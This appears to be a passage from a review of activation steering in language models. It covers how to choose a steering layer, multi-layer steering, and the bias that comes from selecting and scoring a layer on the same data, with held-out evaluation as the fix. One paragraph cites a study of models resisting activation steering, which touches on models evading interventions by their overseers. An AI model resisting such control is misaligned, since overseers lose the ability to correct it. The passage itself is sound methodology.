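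Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, think separation between groups is the wrong criterion for choosing a layer, and warn that steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering. For each example, they compute how the activations change when the target behaviour is present. They then treat these changes as points and measure the total length of the shortest set of lines connecting them. They report more effective steering than with methods based on separation. The two studies differ on what makes a layer suitable, but both treat suitability as something to estimate for each task and model.

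Combining layers avoids having to find a single best one. Wang and colleagues' method does this with four layers, but it applies a full-sized step at each, so the total amount of steering is larger than with one layer. Their result therefore doesn't show that spreading a fixed amount of steering over several layers works better than applying it all at one.

Choosing a layer with the same data used to report its score inflates that score, whichever method is used. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% at each of 32 layers, and an analyst measures it on 100 test examples. The standard error at each layer is 4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 results would average about 88%. The bias is smaller in practice because the layers are tested on the same examples and contain much of the same information, but it doesn't disappear. Searching over both layers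 and steering strengths gives even more chances of a high score by luck.

The solution is to make the choice on one set of examples and report the score on another. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Sadeghi and Becker first chose vectors and reported their accuracy on the same data, then repeated the comparison with separate data for choosing and scoring. The difference between the two results was negligible, probably because they had about 2,900 answers and 1,000 reviews.

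The risk is greater when researchers look for the layer where an effect is most visible. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested two layers of Gemma-2-27B and kept the one that showed more resistance, the effect under study. In Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers chose a layer 41% of the way through the model because it gave clearer results, though they made this choice before the main experiments. They acknowledge that such choices could introduce bias.

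The same bias can distort a comparison between the input and the hidden layers. A model has one embedding layer but often 30 or more hidden layers, so reporting only the best hidden layer gives the hidden layers many more chances to score well by luck. Skean and colleagues' comparison of intermediate layers with a single final layer has a similar imbalance, which might explain some of the smallest gains but not a gain of 16 points. For a fair test, an analyst would choose the hidden layer using validation texts, then score it and the embedding layer on the same new texts.
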